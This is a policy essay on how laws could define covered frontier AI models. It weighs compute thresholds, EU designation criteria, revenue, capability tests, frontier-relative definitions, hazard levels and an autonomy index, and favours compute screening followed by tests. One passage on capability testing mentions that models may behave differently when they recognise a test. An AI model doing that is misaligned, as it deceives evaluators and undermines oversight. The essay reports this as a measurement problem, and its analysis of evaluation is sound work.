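The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training took less than 10^25 operations. An annex to the EU's AI Act lists the criteria: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, the training compute (or its cost, duration or energy use), the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, and the model's reach. The benchmark criterion also covers the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The Act presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users have access to it.

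This list covers many factors that training compute does not measure. A small model with a million users and access to their bank accounts could qualify. But the Act does not assign weights to the criteria, so a developer cannot predict whether a model will qualify, and most of the evidence is available only after the model is built.

The developer's right to rebut the presumption gives the EU a remedy for harmless models above the threshold, just as designation does for dangerous models below it. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with nearly four times the threshold amount of compute, yet by late 2026 the model was far behind the leading ones, and Meta could reasonably argue that it no longer belonged in the class. Rebuttal works better than designation because a developer with a harmless model has every reason to come forward. The developer of a dangerous small model does not, so the Commission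 has to find that model itself.

Revenue is the easiest of the alternatives to apply. A company knows last year's revenue before it trains a model, and auditors have checked the figure. Research spending is harder to measure, because a company such as Google has to decide how much of a shared data centre or an engineer's salary to count as AI research. Regulators can learn little about a model from either figure. A supermarket chain earns far more than $500 million a year, and a laboratory with investors but no product might earn nothing while it trains one of the most capable models. The spending test in Anthropic's proposed framework would cover such a laboratory. SB 53 would still cover it as a frontier developer if it used enough compute, but would not require it to write a safety framework.

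Financial tests, such as revenue thresholds, help determine which developers can afford to comply with a duty. They work best as a second condition alongside a measure of the model, because a developer's revenue doesn't change how dangerous its model is if the model is stolen or openly released. The American laws use them this way.

### Testing what a model can do

Capability tests are the most direct way to measure what the law is concerned with. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recounts this promise and distinguishes thresholds for compute, capability and risk. Most companies chose capability thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety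 Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies and defines a capability threshold as the point where a specific ability would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. A typical threshold is crossed when a model could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon.

Google's and OpenAI's safety policies assess risks separately instead of combining them in one score. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies capability levels that would call for extra protection, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has separate risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation, and for loss of control. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the same four categories. Companies and regulators therefore already share much of the vocabulary they would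 need for a law based on capability.

They agree less on how to take the measurements. Raman and colleagues recommend comparing a model's help with a suitable base case, such as what people can do without the model. Suppose that 5% of novices complete a difficult laboratory task with a search engine and 15% complete it with the model. With 20 people in each group, that is one success against three, which could easily happen by chance. The experimenters would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Such a study is slow and expensive, and the developer may have released another model by the time it is finished.

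Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, and Raman and colleagues treat evaluation deception as a separate risk. Test results also depend on the inference budget. A model's performance in one attempt with a few thousand tokens is weak evidence of what ten thousand copies could do in four days. Raman and colleagues advise leaving a margin of safety, which in practice means strengthening safeguards before a model clearly reaches the dangerous level.

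How far a test can be trusted also depends on the access evaluators have. Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports widespread questions about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance to show how much an audit establishes. At the lowest level, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on information from the company. At the highest, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the most advanced developers soon adopt the second level, and say that the top two are not yet feasible.

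Capability tests are a poor replacement for compute by California's criteria. A developer cannot know the result before training, the procedure is complicated, and outsiders can verify the result only with the developer's cooperation. A developer can give a regulator some warning by testing its previous model and then testing the new one at intervals during training. But the law would still need another way to determine which developers must start testing.

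### A line that moves with the frontier

Brundage and colleagues count a general-purpose system as frontier AI if it performs at least as well as the best systems of a year earlier. This definition never needs a new numerical threshold. It also suits California's review, which aims to keep the law's definition focused on models at the frontier.

The capability index of Ho and colleagues gives a rough idea of how wide the class would be. The best models gained 0.55 on the index each year, almost exactly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If GPT-5 were the best model in the world, the class would extend down to about GPT-4.5.

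The definition would be awkward to apply because a developer starting to train a model does not know what its rivals will release, so it can't tell whether the finished model will be within a year of the best. A regulator would also have to decide whether the state of the art includes unreleased models, such as the one OpenAI used to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. If it does, other companies cannot tell whether their own models meet the definition, but otherwise the most capable model in existence has no effect on it.

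A regulator could avoid part of this by naming a released model as the reference each year, together with a set of tests and a margin. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to give a similar task to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models. CAISI would consult companies, write a definition based on the capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk, and update it as the technology advances.

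This proposal is better than a purely relative definition, which drops a model from the class when better ones appear, even though the model is no less dangerous than before. A law could keep every model in the class until it passes a safety test, but the list of covered models would then grow each year, as it does with a fixed compute threshold.

### Hazard levels from nuclear and biological safety

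*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned American policy paper from November 2026, proposed a scale of hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would write the scale together within six months. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would check them against real incidents. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to models and facilities.

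The paper cites two precedents that work quite differently: the Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

The nuclear categories start from a physical quantity, as compute thresholds do. The department sets a threshold quantity for each radioactive material, according to how much harm a release could cause. An operator with several materials divides the amount of each by its threshold and adds up the fractions. A facility with 0.5 of the threshold quantity of one material and 0.6 of another has a total of 1.1, which puts it in the higher category even though neither material would do so alone. Executive Order 14110 also varied its threshold by type, on a small scale, when it gave biological models a threshold a thousand times lower than the general one.

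Biosafety has four levels, ranging from level 1 for work with harmless strains of bacteria to level 4 for work with viruses such as Ebola. Experts choose the level without a formula, by considering how easily an agent spreads, how severe the disease is, whether a treatment exists, and what the laboratory plans to do with the agent. Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on this system in 2023.

Biosafety is the closer match for AI, because nobody can yet express a model's danger as a fraction of a threshold quantity. But while a pathogen has much the same properties in every laboratory, a model's abilities change when somebody fine-tunes it, connects it to new tools or gives it more inference compute, so an AI hazard level would need regular reassessment. Biologists also had decades of recorded infections to learn from, so six months is very little time to produce an equivalent for AI.

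The framework's best feature is its examiners, because they would let people outside the company verify the levels, although the public would have to trust the examiners' findings. The idea is also gaining support in Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft of December 2026, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them, even internally. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about five in that time.

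### A Kardashev-style scale for autonomous AI

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) ranks AI systems from AAI-0, which follows fixed scripts, through AAI-1 for simple agents, AAI-2 for systems that improve themselves, and AAI-3 for "Baby AGI", to AAI-4 for full artificial general intelligence. It uses ten axes, whereas Kardashev's scale relies on one physical quantity. The axes are autonomy, generality, planning, memory, use of tools, self-revision, coordination, control of robots, accuracy about the world, and economic throughput.

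Each axis runs from 0 to 1. For a raw result r, a lower anchor L and an upper anchor U, the score is

x = (r - L) / (U - L)

with anything below 0 or above 1 cut off. The lower anchor might be the performance of a well-tuned language model, and the upper one that of a team of experts. Chojecki then combines the scores in a weighted geometric mean:

index = (x1^w1 × x2^w2 × ... × x10^w10)^(1/W)

Here w1 to w10 are the weights and W is their sum. By default, self-revision has a weight of 1.5, control of robots 0.5, and everything else 1.

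A geometric mean penalises uneven systems. With two equally weighted axes, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, while an ordinary average would give 0.5. This is reasonable for measuring general autonomy, since an agent that plans brilliantly but remembers nothing is of limited use. But two scores of 0.3 also give 0.3. If one axis measured skill at cyberattacks and the other skill at biology, an expert hacker that is nearly useless at biology would score the same as a system that is mediocre at both, although a regulator would be much more worried about the hacker.

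Even with ten equally weighted axes, very different systems can have the same index. A system that scores 0.9 on nine axes and 0.01 on the tenth has an index of 0.57, as does a system that scores 0.57 on all ten. A zero on any axis makes the index zero. Chojecki defines both AAI-0 and AAI-1 as having no self-revision, so every system at those levels has an index of zero, whether it fills in forms or browses the web and writes software. If a law used the index, a developer could bring a powerful system's index down to zero by switching off its ability to revise itself.

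Some of the axes would also be an odd basis for legal duties. One of them, economic throughput, is the number of tasks a system completes per hour at a required quality, divided by its cost per hour. A developer that halved its prices would raise its customers' score on this axis without changing the model.

Chojecki avoids much of the averaging problem by assigning levels based on separate gates as well as the index. AAI-3, for example, requires at least 0.7 for planning and 0.5 for coordination, as well as steady self-improvement in several fields. The system must also find and install a new kind of tool, and the resulting gain must disappear when testers remove the tool. These gates keep the differences between axes visible, but a system must pass all of them to reach a level, so one that scored 0.4 on coordination and 0.9 on everything else would not reach AAI-3. Requiring every gate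 makes sense for deciding whether to call a system general intelligence, but safety duties should begin when a system passes any one dangerous threshold, as in the company frameworks. Sagan's addition to Kardashev's scale also avoided averaging by putting a letter for information beside the number for power.

The scale's measure of self-improvement, which is the gain in the index per unit of resources spent, may be its most useful part for a regulator. Chojecki compares the agent with a frozen copy to find out how much of an improvement is the agent's own work. In one example, an agent installs a new indexing tool and its score rises from 0.78 to 0.84, while the frozen copy's rises from 0.78 to 0.80, so the agent gets credit for only 0.04 of the 0.06 gain. California's proposed cap on recursive self-improvement would need a measurement like this. However, Chojecki has illustrated the scale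 only with synthetic experiments, so legislatures cannot yet look up how existing models rank.

### Compute first, then tests

No measure does well on all four criteria.

| Measure | Known before training? | Simple? | Verifiable by outsiders? | Follows capability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Fairly | Yes, with suppliers' records or logs | Loosely |
| EU criteria with designation and rebuttal | Mostly not | No | In part | Fairly well, if the Commission has good evidence |
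| Revenue or research spending | Yes | Revenue yes, spending less so | Yes, from audited accounts | Hardly |
| Capability tests | No | No | Only with access to the model | Closely, if the tests are sound |
| Distance from the frontier | No | Easy to state, hard to apply | For released models | In rank, not in level of danger |
| Hazard levels | Provisionally | Easy to read, hard to assign | Yes, by examiners with full access | Closely, if assessors keep them up to date |
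| Chojecki's index | No | No | Only with access and logs | Poorly for uneven systems |

Of these measures, capability tests best complement training compute. Heim and Koessler favour a two-stage design in which compute determines which models are tested, and the results determine which safeguards they need. Raman and colleagues observe that compute has become the common initial metric for identifying models that need further evaluation. Their preference for "good, not perfect" thresholds suits a first stage, where a false alarm leads to only one round of tests.

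The division of labour also makes the law harder to avoid than the chip rules were. Nvidia could design a product around the export formula because passing it settled the matter. A developer above the compute line gains nothing from improving some quantity that the filter leaves out, because the tests come next. It could still stay below the line altogether, and this is the serious objection to the design. However good the tests are, they cannot identify a model that never reaches them. The share of dangerous models that the law finds is the share that passes through the filter multiplied by the share that the tests then recognise. With invented figures:

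| Dangerous models above the compute line | Share of those that the tests recognise | Dangerous models found |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 54% |
| 60% | 99% | 59% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |

If a two-stage law sets its filter too high, almost perfect tests add only five percentage points, while lowering the filter adds 27. If McCandlish's account of Anthropic's training compute is right, a filter at 10^26 would have left most of the Claude models released in 2026 untested.

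According to Kumar and Manning's forecasts for the end of 2028, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would only slightly more than double the number of models above it. The burden on each developer matters more than this increase. At Clark's 2024 prices, a $2 million audit would add nearly 30% to the price of a 10^25 FLOP training run, while a $50,000 automated screening test would add less than 1%. A sensible design would therefore start with cheap screening for every model above a low threshold and reserve expensive studies for models that do well on it.

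The three federal bills before Congress in December 2026 already centre on the second stage. Hashim and colleagues write that under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would run an evaluation regime and could block dangerous models. The White House is moving faster, and its SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Each scheme still needs a rule for who counts as a frontier developer.

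A regulator that sets the threshold too high is also likely to miss the problem. If it tests only models above the threshold, it will find dangerous models only there, and the record will seem to justify the threshold. Testing other models would help, such as those that the regulator designates, that score surprisingly high on a public benchmark, or that are distilled from a model the law already covers. Random checks would help too. If five of 200 models below the threshold were dangerous, a regulator that tested 20 at random, with a test that made no mistakes, would have a 41% chance of finding at least one of the five. At $50,000 each, 20 checks a year would cost $1 million, which the state could pay so that small developers did not have to.
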